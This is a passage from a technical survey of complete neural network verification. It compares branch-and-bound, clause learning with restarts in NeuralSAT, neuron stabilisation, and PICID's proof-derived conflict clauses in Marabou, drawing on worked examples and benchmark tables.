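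The methods in that comparison differ in more than one way, however. Planet and Reluplex kept GLPK, while every other method used Gurobi. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, an extended version of the study, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) ask readers to keep this difference in mind. reluBaB also samples for witnesses and always continues with the case that has the lowest bound. Planet has the advantage of being written in C++, while reluBaB is written in Python. The gap in nodes is so large that better bounds very likely explain much of it, but its exact size is a poor measure of their effect.

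The comparison between BaB and BaBSB is cleaner because they differ only in how they choose which input to split on. BaBSB's better choice cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten. Splitting on inputs instead of phases made little difference by itself, though these networks have only five inputs.

The integer programs are another fairly clean test. Gurobi was much slower on ACAS Xu with bounds from interval arithmetic than with bounds from Planet's relaxation. This agrees with Ehlers's result for Gurobi and the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues.

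The study's only finding about clause learning is that a solver without it could beat Planet and Reluplex on these benchmarks. The study included no solver that both recomputed bounds and learned clauses.

### Larger networks reverse one of the findings

Two of the NeurIPS reviewers had asked for larger networks or a wider choice of branching methods, and the extended version added both. The new networks included two convolutional MNIST networks with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLUs. As a first filter, Bunel and colleagues tested the other solvers on queries that the integer program could solve within 100 seconds, using the same time limit. Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB solved none of the queries.

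This selection favours integer programming, and it may not have tested Planet's search at all. On the smaller network, a single LP takes about 0.17 seconds, even with Gurobi. Planet begins by solving two LPs per neuron, which at that speed would take about seven minutes for the ReLUs alone, so it probably ran out of time before MiniSat made its first decision. reluBaB recomputes all bounds by LP after every split. This was its main advantage over Planet on ACAS Xu, but here the LPs were so slow that it made the method useless.

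A new method, BaBSR, did much better with cheap bounds and a careful choice of phase. It solves only one LP per case, and scores every undecided ReLU with a formula that needs a single backward pass through the network:

```
r     = u/(u - l)
score = | min(r*v*b, (r - 1)*v*b) - u*l/(u - l)*max(v, 0) |
```

Here b is the neuron's bias, and v estimates how strongly a larger h would lower f. The term −u·l/(u − l) is the height of the triangle at a = 0, which is the largest error the relaxation allows for that neuron. A neuron scores highly if this error is large and the output depends on the neuron.

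In the running example, f contains h1 with coefficient 1 and h2 with coefficient −1, so v is −1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The scores are 0.83 and 1.0, so BaBSR splits on h2, which settles the query. MiniSat could just as well start with h1.

Overall, BaBSR was the best method on both networks. On the smaller network, its lead over integer programming shrank on the harder queries, and BaBSR fell slightly behind on the hardest ones. Bunel and colleagues suspect that its scores become unreliable after many splits.

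The scores also fail when neurons in a layer are strongly correlated, because fixing one phase then changes the bounds of many others. To test this, Bunel and colleagues built TwinStream, a set of 81 small artificial queries. Each network subtracts the outputs of two identical halves and adds a positive constant, so the output is always that constant and every query is unreachable. Integer programming did best on these queries, BaBSR did poorly, and Reluplex wrongly returned "reachable" several times.

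Planet soon stopped being the standard baseline. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) chose its baselines from these results and treated integer programming with Planet's bounds as a strong baseline. Ehlers's relaxation stayed in use longer than his solver. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes an LP built from the relaxation as a typical way to compute bounds in branch-and-bound verifiers.

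## NeuralSAT: clause learning with bound propagation and restarts

NeuralSAT combines good bounds, a careful choice of which neuron to branch on, and clause learning, a combination that Bunel and colleagues never tested. Like Planet, it separates the SAT search from the checking, but it does most of the checking with linear bound propagation, which can run on a GPU, and it adds restarts. Duong and colleagues wrote the tool in Python with textbook versions of the CDCL components.

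### The search loop

NeuralSAT creates one Boolean variable per ReLU. Slightly condensed, its algorithm is:

```
create the phase variables and their "active or inactive" clauses

repeat:
    clear all phases, but keep the learned clauses
    repeat:
        apply unit propagation
        run the deduction step
        if neither finds a conflict:
            if every neuron has a phase: answer "reachable"
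            decide another phase, one level deeper
        else:
            if the current level is 0: answer "unreachable"
            learn a clause and backjump
        if the restart rule applies: leave the inner loop
```

NeuralSAT makes decisions using Filtered Smart Branching, which builds on the branching work of Bunel and colleagues. For each undecided neuron, the solver quickly estimates the output bounds that would result from fixing its phase. It chooses the neuron whose split would do most to rule out the output condition, then picks one of the neuron's two phases at random.

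In the 2023 experiments, NeuralSAT restarted after 300 phase patterns or 50 seconds. Each new run splits the neurons in a different order.

Before this search begins, NeuralSAT runs two attack programs that look for a witness, one by sampling inputs and the other by following the network's gradient. If either finds one, the search is unnecessary. For networks with few inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT can also avoid the search by dividing the input ranges and solving each part separately.

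### The deduction step

The deduction step does the work of Planet's LP and its search for implied phases, in this order:

1. Solve an LP with the input limits, the output condition and the linear constraints of every neuron that has a phase. If it is infeasible, report a conflict. If it is feasible and no neuron is undecided, the query is reachable.
2. Use the same LP to tighten the limits on the inputs.
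3. Propagate bounds from the tightened inputs through the network.
4. Compare the output bounds with the output condition, and report a conflict if they cannot both hold.
5. Fix the phase of each undecided neuron whose bounds now allow only one.

NeuralSAT's LP is weaker than Planet's because it omits the triangle relaxation and ignores the ReLU constraints of undecided neurons. NeuralSAT approximates those neurons only in the third step.

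After each decision, NeuralSAT checks every undecided variable for an implied value. SMT researchers usually advise against this because it takes too long, but NeuralSAT already computes bounds on the hidden neurons when it bounds the output, so it only has to read off their signs. Duong and colleagues measured an average overhead of 4% and a median of 2%, with the largest networks as the outliers.

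### Linear bound propagation

Where interval arithmetic passes numbers from layer to layer, linear bound propagation passes linear expressions. For a neuron whose pre-activation a lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it needs one straight line above the ReLU function and one below:

```
s*a  <=  h  <=  u*(a - l)/(u - l)        with s between 0 and 1
```

The upper line is the upper side of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with slope s, and any slope from 0 to 1 is valid because s·a is at most a for positive a and at most zero for negative a. A common rule minimizes the area between the two lines by setting s to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise.

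To bound the output from above, the solver starts with the output's equation. It replaces each h with its upper line if h has a positive coefficient and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. It then writes each a in terms of the previous layer and repeats the process until only inputs remain.

In the running example, y = −h1 + h2 − 1, where a1 lies between −0.5 and 2.5 and a2 between −4 and 2. The upper line for the second neuron is (a2 + 4)/3, and the lower line for the first is s·a1. Substituting both gives

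```
y <= -s*a1 + (a2 + 4)/3 - 1
   = (1/3 + s/2)*x1 + (1/3 - s/2)*x2 - s
```

The largest value of this expression is easy to find, because each input can simply take whichever of its limits makes the expression larger. No LP solver is involved. The result depends on the slope:

| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 |
| Linear bounds with s = 0 | 1 |
| Linear bounds with s = 1 (the common rule) | 0.167 |
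| Linear bounds with s = 2/3 | 0 |
| LP over the triangles | 0 |
| True maximum | −0.5 |

With the best slopes, the bound equals the LP's as long as the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, because choosing the slopes amounts to solving the LP's dual. A solver can therefore set the initial slopes by a simple rule and improve them only as far as is worthwhile. α,β-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

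The whole computation consists of matrix multiplications, so a GPU can do it for many neurons at once. The largest network in Duong and colleagues' tests has 62,464 neurons. Computing a lower and an upper bound for each neuron by LP, as Planet does once at the start, would require solving about 125,000 LPs, which is too many to repeat after every decision.

NeuralSAT gets its linear bounds from LiRPA, a software library by the team behind NeuralSAT's main competitor, α,β-CROWN. The two verifiers therefore use much the same bounding method.

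### A run on the example

The query asks whether y can be at least −0.25.

1. At level 0, the LP is feasible and linear bound propagation gives y ≤ 0.167, so the query stays open. Suppose the solver decides "h2 inactive".
2. With h2 = 0, the LP is still feasible, because it contains no constraint that keeps the undecided h1 from being negative. The bounds do know that h1 is at least zero, so y is at most −1. This is a conflict. NeuralSAT learns "h2 active" and returns to level 0.
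3. Unit propagation makes h2 active, which requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1. The LP uses this to raise the lower limit of x2 from −2 to 0. Now a1 is at least 0.5, so the first neuron is active too and needs no approximation. The output bound becomes −0.5, which is a conflict at level 0, and the query is unreachable.

Planet's LP would have detected the conflict in the second step directly. Duong and colleagues work through the same network with the weaker condition y > 0 and bounds as loose as those from interval arithmetic. Their third step leaves y ≤ 0.5, so the solver infers only that h1 is active, and the LP finds the contradiction in the fourth iteration.

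### What goes into a clause

Replacing LPs with bound propagation makes conflicts harder to explain. An infeasible LP contains an infeasible subset of constraints, which elastic filtering can search for. When the output bounds reveal a conflict, every phase fixed so far may have contributed, and the bounds alone don't show which did.

NeuralSAT's published pseudocode has no counterpart to the elastic filter. Its conflict analysis uses the implication graph, which records which phases the solver decided and which followed from others. Resolution on this graph can replace an implied phase with the decisions that led to it, but it can't identify decisions that were irrelevant to the bounds, so a clause may list most or all of the current decisions. Isac and colleagues group NeuralSAT with CDCL-like verifiers that they say either learn clauses naively or make extra solver calls to shorten them.

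As discussed for Planet, a clause that lists every decision helps only once the order of decisions changes, as it does after a restart. It is therefore plausible that clause learning and restarts work well together here, and Duong and colleagues' main experiment tests this combination.

### The restart experiment

Many competition queries take only seconds, often because an attack program finds a witness or a single round of bound propagation proves that none exists. Duong and colleagues therefore built a harder set, CIFAR_GDVB. They used a generator called GDVB to produce 42 architectural variants of an image classifier with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They combined these variants with 39 robustness properties and discarded the queries that the branch-and-bound verifiers α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. This left 60 queries, all unreachable.

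With a limit of half an hour per query, NeuralSAT solved 38 of the 60 queries without restarts and 58 with up to three restarts per query. With restarts, the median number of iterations fell by 11% and the median number of decisions by 9%. Restarts added a little time on the ten fastest queries.

The increase from 38 to 58 is large, but the experiment does not show what caused it. Clause learning was on in both settings, and a restart both changes the order of decisions and lets the solver apply old clauses to the new order. Separating these effects would require running NeuralSAT with restarts but no learned clauses, and Duong and colleagues report no such run.

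The NeuralSAT paper's argument that restarts do little without learned clauses isn't obviously right. In the 1990s, random restarts sped up SAT solvers that learned no clauses, because a bad early guess can waste far more time than several fresh starts take. NeuralSAT's restart rule also limits how much it can learn before its last run. Each of the first three runs ends after at most 300 phase patterns, so the last run starts with clauses learned from at most about 900 patterns. Those clauses may be very useful, but a luckier order of decisions could also explain a good part of the gain.

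### NeuralSAT against other verifiers in 2023

Duong and colleagues compared NeuralSAT with α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, nnenum (a verifier that combines several kinds of set approximation) and two versions of Marabou. Besides the new queries, they used four benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2022: ACAS Xu, fully connected MNIST networks (MNISTFC), CIFAR-10 classifiers (CIFAR2020), and networks with residual connections (RESNET). The time limit for these four benchmarks was 15 minutes. Each cell gives the number of unreachable queries solved, then the number of reachable ones.

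| Benchmark (neurons per network) | Known answers | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | MN-BaB | nnenum | Marabou (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (300) | 139 / 47 | 139 / 46 | 137 / 47 | 105 / 47 | 139 / 47 | 138 / 46 |
| MNISTFC (500–1,500) | 56 / 23 | 56 / 22 | 34 / 23 | 36 / 10 | 39 / 13 | 35 / 20 |
| CIFAR2020 (17,000–62,000) | 149 / 43 | 148 / 42 | 144 / 43 | 145 / 36 | 50 / 18 | – |
| RESNET (11,000) | 49 / 23 | 49 / 23 | 38 / 23 | 34 / 23 | – | – |
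| CIFAR_GDVB (9,000–49,000) | 60 / 0 | 60 / 0 | 58 / 0 | 47 / 0 | – | – |
| Total | 453 / 136 | 452 / 133 | 411 / 136 | 367 / 116 | 228 / 78 | 173 / 66 |

NeuralSAT came second overall. It was the only tool to find all 136 witnesses, though the two attack programs may have found many of them before the search began. It did worst on the small MNIST networks, where it proved 34 of 56 queries unreachable. nnenum and the 2021 version of Marabou did slightly better there, and α,β-CROWN proved all 56. The 2022 version of Marabou did worse than the 2021 version on both benchmarks it could run.

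α,β-CROWN had the advantage of manual tuning. Its developers had set about ten parameters for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout.

Duong and colleagues see the results on large networks as evidence for clause learning. NeuralSAT could run these networks, whereas Marabou, which also follows DPLL(T) but learned no clauses at the time, could not. But the two tools differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show much. Marabou stopped with errors on all the CIFAR2020 queries, so those runs give no evidence about its search. α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB handled the same large networks without CDCL. Like NeuralSAT, they propagate bounds on a GPU, which seems a likelier reason for NeuralSAT's success at this scale.

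### Sixteen literals among 62,464 neurons

Duong and colleagues report that the learned clauses averaged 16 literals on the largest network, which has 62,464 neurons. A 16-literal clause forbids one combination of 16 phases and leaves the other 62,448 neurons free, so they calculate that it excludes 2^62448 full phase patterns.

The count of excluded patterns is correct but misleading, because a clause with 16 literals excludes only 1 in 2^16, or 1 in 65,536, of all patterns. If every clause had 16 literals, the solver would need at least 65,536 of them to cover the whole space. The solver would probably never have had to search most of the excluded patterns anyway. Many match no input, like the pattern "h1 inactive, h2 active" in the running example, and the first round of bound propagation may rule out most of the rest by fixing phases throughout the network.

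Plain branch-and-bound, which learns no clauses, also rules out 2^62448 patterns when it closes a case after 16 decisions. Estimating how much work a clause saved requires comparing its length with the number of decisions in force when the solver learned it. An average length of 16 is impressive if the solver was 60 decisions deep, but not if it was 16 deep.

### Neuron stabilisation and parallel search

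The next version, which its developers originally called VeriStable, brought back exact solving for a few neurons at a time. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a neuron stable if the phases already fixed imply its own. Bound propagation misses some stable neurons, so VeriStable uses a MILP solver to look for more.

VeriStable builds a MILP from the network, the query and the current phases. It then sorts the undecided neurons by how close their nearer bound is to zero, since a small improvement may fix their phases, and selects the first 64. For each neuron, it tightens the nearer bound first and the other only if the phase is still undecided. This is a selective form of Planet's initial tightening. VeriStable includes the output condition, as Planet does, and can repeat the tightening during the search.

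In the developers' example network, which has four hidden neurons, bound propagation places one neuron's pre-activation between −0.16 and 0.9. An exact solver raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron is active and the search needs to consider only the other three.

VeriStable also changed the search. After each decision, the solver adds both phases to a list of open cases, and it processes up to 4,000 cases at a time. It no longer backjumps, because the alternative to each decision is already on the list. It pools the clauses from each round and uses them in the next. This is close to a parallel branch-and-bound search with a shared store of clauses.

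To measure the effect of each change, the developers made another hard benchmark from 38 variants of an MNIST network. They discarded every query that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds, which left 90. The results include only the 51 that at least one tool could solve, all of them unreachable, with a limit of 900 seconds per query. Timeouts count as 900 seconds in the mean time.

| Version | Solved, out of 51 | Mean time |
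|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT, none of the changes | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

Stabilisation and parallel search account for most of the improvement, and they help far more together than separately. Duong and colleagues explain that stabilisation narrows the search tree, so parallel search can cover more of it. Stabilisation fixes the most phases early in the search, when fixing each one saves the most work. Restarts add three queries to parallel search alone and ten when stabilisation is also on. Clause learning is on in every row, so this experiment does not measure its effect either.

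On this benchmark, VeriStable beat α,β-CROWN 48 to 40, and MN-BaB scored 20. The choice of queries favoured VeriStable, because the developers removed those that its two rivals found easy but did not apply the same filter to VeriStable. The results on the older benchmarks are more informative. VeriStable solved every ACAS Xu query and proved 55 of the 56 queries unreachable on MNISTFC, where results had been weak in 2023.

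### The 2025 version

VeriStable's changes became part of NeuralSAT. The 2025 tool paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, *NeuralSAT*, describes two more. For networks with many outputs, such as classifiers with 100 classes, the tool handles several output conditions together, which uses much less memory but gives looser bounds. For small fully connected ReLU networks, it first runs a MILP solver on the whole query and starts its own search only if that fails.

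The developers tested NeuralSAT on 12 benchmarks from VNN-COMP 2024, with 340 networks of up to 68 million parameters and a limit of 500 seconds per query.

| Verifier | Unreachable | Reachable | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, tuned for each benchmark | 1,298 | 982 | 88.8% |
| NeuralSAT, 2025 | 1,296 | 981 | 88.7% |
| NeuralSAT, 2024 | 1,201 | 973 | 84.7% |
| α,β-CROWN, default settings | 892 | 954 | 71.9% |

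NeuralSAT nearly matched the tuned version of α,β-CROWN without any tuning. Its lead over α,β-CROWN's default settings reflects convenience more than search methods. On one benchmark, the default version solved nothing while the tuned version solved 98%, apparently because the default configuration did not suit the networks.

The gains since 2024 came mostly from changes other than clause learning. The change for large outputs raised the share of queries solved from 72.5% to 91.0% on Tiny ImageNet and from 64.5% to 76.5% on CIFAR-100. On Safe NLP, a set of small language-classification networks, the share rose from 94.3% to 98.1% because the MILP solver handled queries that would otherwise have gone to the clause-learning search.

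NeuralSAT finished second in VNN-COMP 2025. The project has also produced CoVeNN, a compositional verification tool that Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) present in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*.

NeuralSAT's developers acknowledge on the project page that bugs in the version they entered in 2023 led to unsound results, and they report having fixed the bugs. They have since worked on proofs of "unreachable" answers in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer).

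### Experiments that switch learned clauses off

The cleanest test so far uses Marabou. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* compares the solver with and without clauses saved from one query for use in later, narrower queries on the same network.

One task was to find how far an MNIST image can change before its classification changes, which takes a series of queries per image. Stored clauses cut the mean time from 316 to 234 seconds, and the solver finished 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160. Another task used 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller. Whenever a query timed out, the solver cut the input region in half and tried each half with a longer time limit. Stored clauses cut the mean time on this task from 84 to 44 seconds. A third task was to find the smallest set of pixels that determines a traffic-sign classifier's answer. The final sets were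 almost the same size with and without stored clauses.

The clauses contributed surprisingly little to these speed-ups. In the first task, the solver recorded about 107 clauses per image, but they closed a case or implied a phase only about eight times. In the spacecraft task, they did so fewer than two times on average. Using a clause even once near the top of a search tree can save a lot of work, and in the spacecraft task a small saving could let an attempt finish just before its time limit and avoid two further runs. Still, clauses that list every decision are rarely used, even when the solver can apply them in a second search.

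These experiments measure how much clauses help across queries, whereas NeuralSAT uses its clauses within a single query. The closest comparison for that case is between Marabou and PICID, which Isac and colleagues built by adding a clause-learning SAT solver to Marabou. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID also chooses its decisions differently. PICID's clauses leave out decisions that played no part in the conflict, unlike the clauses in the incremental experiments.

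## PICID: conflict clauses taken from infeasibility proofs

PICID connects CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver, to Marabou, the verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Its developers had already extended Marabou to write a proof for each "unreachable" answer that a separate program could check. Each proof records why every case failed, and PICID takes its conflict clauses from these proofs.

### Marabou before clause learning

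Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex, but *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that has changed a great deal. In each subproblem of the search, it tightens bounds with linear bound propagation, then tries to repair all the broken ReLU pairs together by minimising their total error. If this fails, it splits on the neuron that seems to affect the error most. Marabou came second overall in VNN-COMP 2023 and scored highest among CPU-based verifiers.

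Marabou's search followed DPLL(T) but stored no learned clauses, and in 2024 Wu and colleagues still called full clause learning an ongoing effort. Part of the difficulty was engineering, because a SAT solver may jump back many levels after a conflict, and the theory solver must then restore its bounds and phases. Version 2.0 introduced data structures that do this automatically, partly to prepare for clause learning. The harder problem was probably that conflict analysis needs a reason for every derived bound. Marabou tightens bounds in many ways, and several of these routines did not record which decisions a bound depended on.

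Version 2.0 also changed how decisions reach the simplex solver. For each ReLU, Marabou adds a variable g = h − a, which is never negative. Setting g ≤ 0 makes the neuron active, and setting h ≤ 0 makes it inactive. Each decision therefore only changes a bound on a single variable, and the equations stay the same throughout the search. This more than halved the running time of simplex and made failures easier to trace.

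### Multipliers that prove a contradiction

According to the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, a system of them has no solution exactly when some combination of them is absurd. To find the combination, one multiplies each inequality by a number that is zero or more and adds up the results. In the running example, the pattern "h1 inactive, h2 active" fails this way:

```
1 * (  x1 - x2 >=  2 )      h1 inactive
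1 * (  x1 + x2 >=  1 )      h2 active
2 * ( -x1      >= -1 )      upper limit on x1
0 * (       x2 >= -2 )      lower limit on x2
----------------------
             0 >=  1
```

Anyone can check this proof by addition. The multipliers also show which constraints cause the contradiction. The limit on x2 has multiplier zero, so it is not part of the contradiction. The other three constraints form the infeasible subset that earlier gave the clause "h1 active or h2 inactive". MILP solvers use the same kind of multipliers in dual proof analysis.

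A simplex solver can produce the multipliers as it runs, and Isac, Barrett and colleagues modified Marabou to store them (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). Marabou represents a query as equations plus bounds on single variables, so their version of the lemma combines equations into one with zero on the right-hand side. A checker then computes the largest value the left-hand side can take, using upper bounds for variables with positive coefficients and lower bounds for those with negative coefficients. If that value is below zero, the equation cannot hold.

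A simplex run can tighten thousands of bounds, many of which are never needed. Marabou therefore stores only one set of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. It updates these multipliers so that they always trace the current bounds back to bounds from the query, the decisions or the ReLU rules described next.

### Proof trees and lemmas

Some bounds follow from the shape of the ReLU function and cannot be justified by combining equations. For example, if a is at most 3, then h is at most 3. Marabou records such a step as a bound-tightening lemma, which contains the new bound, the multipliers that prove the old one, and the ReLU rule that connects them.

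The proof of an "unreachable" answer is a tree. Each inner node splits on the phase of one neuron, each leaf holds the multipliers that refute its case, and lemmas sit at the node where the solver derived them. In the PICID paper, Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 1:

```
a1 = x1 - x2          h1 = max(0, a1)
a2 = 2*x2 + x3        h2 = max(0, a2)

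y  = h2 - h1
```

The query is whether y can be −2 or less. At the root, the solver determines that a2 cannot be negative, so the second neuron is active. It records the lemma g2 ≤ 0 and then splits on the first neuron.

- **h1 active.** The multipliers combine the equations into x1 − 3·x2 − x3 + g1 − g2 + y = 0. Here x1 is at most 1, g1 is at most 0 because the neuron is active, and y is at most −2. The other three terms cannot raise the sum, so the left-hand side is at most −1.
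- **h1 inactive.** The output equation alone is enough. Written as −h2 + h1 + y = 0, its left-hand side is at most −2.

(A solver that knew h1 ≤ 1 would not need the split, because y could then be no lower than −1.)

A program checks a proof by walking through the tree, confirming that each split covers both phases, and recalculating each combination. Checking is much simpler than the search and needs no division, so rounding is less of a problem. The tree can still be enormous, and no proof format can guarantee short proofs for all unreachable queries unless NP equals coNP, which few theorists expect.

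In 2022, Isac and colleagues tested the method on 113 unreachable ACAS Xu queries. Writing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, although they had to switch off the parts of Marabou that did not yet produce explanations for their bounds. The checker accepted all but 77 of more than 1.46 million leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed in full. The checker can pass any leaf that fails to the SMT solver cvc5, since a leaf is usually far easier to solve than the whole query.

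### Removing lemmas that the proof doesn't need

Marabou records lemmas as it derives them, before it is clear which ones will be needed. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to remove the unnecessary ones.

Dependency analysis starts at a leaf and lists the bounds that its combination uses. If one of them comes from a lemma, the analysis continues with that lemma's own multipliers. Any lemma the analysis never reaches can be removed. In the example above, neither combination needs g2 ≤ 0, so the lemma is superfluous. The active case contains g2 but needs only the lower bound g2 ≥ 0, which always holds.

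Dependency minimisation also uses slack in the contradiction to drop lemmas. In another small example from the paper, the combined left-hand side is at most −2 when a lemma lowers one variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the maximum is −1, which is still a contradiction, so the lemma can be dropped. The algorithm tries the lemmas with the smallest contributions first, which lets it drop as many as possible from each combination.

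The following table shows the effect of using both. Proof size is the number of multiplier vectors, and the means cover only queries that every version solved.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time (s) | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 → 8 | +11% |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 → 3 | +7% |
| CORA (digit classifier) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | +24% |
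| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −2% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +5% |
| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | +2% |

Dependency analysis removed most of the lemmas. It also saved memory, because Marabou can delete a lemma once it has finished the part of the tree below it. Without minimisation, Marabou ran out of its 16 GB on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. With dependency analysis alone, it never ran out of memory, and it proved 107 queries unreachable, up from 82.

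### From a minimised proof to a clause

PICID needs only a small addition to this procedure. When Marabou refutes a case, PICID traces each bound in the combination to its source:

1. If the bound comes from the query, PICID ignores it.
2. If it comes from a decision, PICID adds the opposite phase to the clause.
3. If it comes from a lemma that the proof needs, PICID repeats the process with the lemma's multipliers, looking only at earlier lemmas.

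In the example, the active case gives the clause "h1 inactive" and the inactive case gives "h1 active". These clauses contradict each other, so the query is unreachable.

Taking the clause from the proof helps when some decisions are irrelevant. Suppose the solver had first decided "h2 active" instead of deriving it. A clause that negates every decision would be "h2 inactive or h1 inactive". The combination does not use g2 ≤ 0, so PICID still learns just "h1 inactive", without solving another LP. Minimisation also helps, because a lemma may depend on decisions of its own, and dropping the lemma keeps those decisions out of the clause.

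CaDiCaL uses a standard interface to report each phase assignment and backjump to Marabou and to request implied phases. Marabou tightens its bounds and returns any phases that follow. If CaDiCaL needs a reason clause for an implied phase, PICID builds it from the multipliers too, so conflict analysis doesn't have to treat every earlier decision as a cause.

### Proof-based clauses compared with elastic filtering

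Planet's elastic filter solves at least one extra LP per conflict, and usually another for each phase it lists in the conflict clause. PICID only multiplies vectors by the matrix of equations, once for the leaf and once for each lemma it traces, so it avoids more computation as the number of conflicts grows.

Neither method guarantees the shortest clause. There may be many valid sets of multipliers for the same failure, and PICID uses the one simplex finds, even if another would involve fewer decisions. Elastic filtering isn't tied to one proof, so it can sometimes find a shorter clause. Isac and colleagues do not report clause lengths, so running times are the only evidence.

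The most useful test, in an early version of the PICID paper, compares ways of forming clauses on the robot-navigation benchmark, whose networks have only 32 hidden neurons.

| Solver | Mean time, unreachable | Mean time, reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou, no clause learning | 8.29 s | 0.054 s |
| Clauses that negate all decisions | 3.18 s | 0.094 s |
| Clauses found with Gurobi | 3.09 s | 0.091 s |
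| Clauses read from proofs | 2.34 s | 0.066 s |

The Gurobi version presumably uses that solver's built-in search for an irreducible infeasible subset, a method related to elastic filtering. Its clauses should be short, but it was barely faster than the version with full-length clauses. The extra solver calls seem to have used up nearly all the time that the short clauses saved in search. Reading clauses from proofs took about a quarter less time than either version.

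The largest improvement, from 8.29 to 3.18 seconds, came with the full-length clauses. Such clauses do little within a single depth-first search (see the section on Planet), so much of this gain probably comes from other differences between the solvers, such as the order of decisions, rather than from clause learning.

A second test used the ACAS Xu networks with a generous time limit. Marabou solved 175 of 180 queries, and every clause-learning version solved all 180. On the queries that all versions solved, clause learning reduced the mean time from 6,551 to 2,550 seconds. Adding restarts reduced it to 2,308 seconds, and adding both restarts and a decision rule that favours neurons in recent conflicts reduced it to 2,204. Restarts helped far less here than in the NeuralSAT experiment.

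Isac and colleagues tried to shorten the clauses further. Their procedure removes literals by binary search and checks whether the old multipliers still give a contradiction without those decisions, so it doesn't need to solve new LPs, but it still raised the mean time from 2,550 to 2,769 seconds.

*DeepCDCL* keeps Planet's filter but runs it on separate threads so that the search doesn't have to wait for it. This needs spare processor cores, and a short clause may arrive after the search has moved on. PICID has its clause as soon as the conflict occurs, but it can use only bounds for which Marabou can produce explanations.

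### PICID against Marabou

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with proof-producing Marabou on four benchmarks. They also tested a parallel mode, which divides a query among several workers and joins their proofs. Each cell lists the results for Marabou, PICID and parallel PICID, in that order. The mean times cover only queries that all three solved.

| Benchmark (queries) | Unreachable | Reachable | Solving time, unreachable (s) | Checking time (s) |
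|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 84 / 98 / 109 | 40 / 41 / 45 | 647 / 256 / 147 | 566 / 173 / 329 |
| Cersyve (20) | 8 / 9 / 10 | 10 / 9 / 9 | 253 / 90 / 56 | 272 / 80 / 200 |
| SafeNLP (1,080) | 204 / 249 / 267 | 576 / 626 / 635 | 115 / 19 / 9 | 232 / 50 / 70 |
| MNIST_FC (540) | 166 / 212 / 200 | 37 / 30 / 63 | 336 / 58 / 52 | 37 / 9 / 24 |

PICID proved 568 queries unreachable, 23% more than Marabou's 462, and was 2.5 to 6 times as fast on those that both solved. Its results on reachable queries were mixed. On the MNIST networks, PICID found seven fewer witnesses than Marabou and took almost twice as long. *DeepCDCL* had the same weakness on its MNIST networks.

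The parallel mode solves most kinds of query faster, but its proofs take longer to check. The workers do not share clauses, so they probably prove many of the same facts separately.

These results show that PICID is slow compared with the leading verifiers, which solve the whole ACAS Xu benchmark. But it has little competition among solvers that write proofs in a standard format. In a preliminary test, one such solver, cvc5, did not solve any ACAS Xu queries in two hours.

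### Where better bounds beat learned clauses

The baseline in that comparison was a restricted Marabou, because some of Marabou's best bound computations do not work in proof mode. The early version of the paper also tests clause learning against Marabou with all its optimisations, and against NeuralSAT. The queries involve activation patterns, which are sets of phases typical of a class. A query is satisfiable if some input matches the pattern of one class, avoids certain patterns of other classes, and is still misclassified. An input avoids a pattern if at least one of the pattern's neurons has the opposite phase. This condition is a clause, so such queries should suit a SAT solver.

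| Patterns to avoid | Queries | Marabou with clause learning | Optimised Marabou | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 235 | 37 | 47 | 188 |
| One | 912 | 396 | 239 | 506 |
| Two | 1,020 | 612 | 408 | 156 |
| Two, tighter input limits | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,018 |

Every solved query in the first three rows was reachable. Clause learning did better than optimised Marabou once there were patterns to avoid. NeuralSAT's attack program found all the witnesses in these rows, so its results don't measure its search. With the attack program switched off, NeuralSAT solved none of these queries.

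In the last row, optimised Marabou needed only 10 seconds on average, compared with 430 for the clause-learning version and 766 for NeuralSAT, even though every solved query was unreachable, the case where clause learning should help most. Isac and colleagues suspect that the tighter limits made Marabou's symbolic bound propagation, which their clause-learning version could not use, very effective. If a solver has to explain every bound, weaker bounds may slow it down more than learned clauses speed it up, at least until its developers find a way to explain the stronger bounds too.

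### What a checkable proof adds

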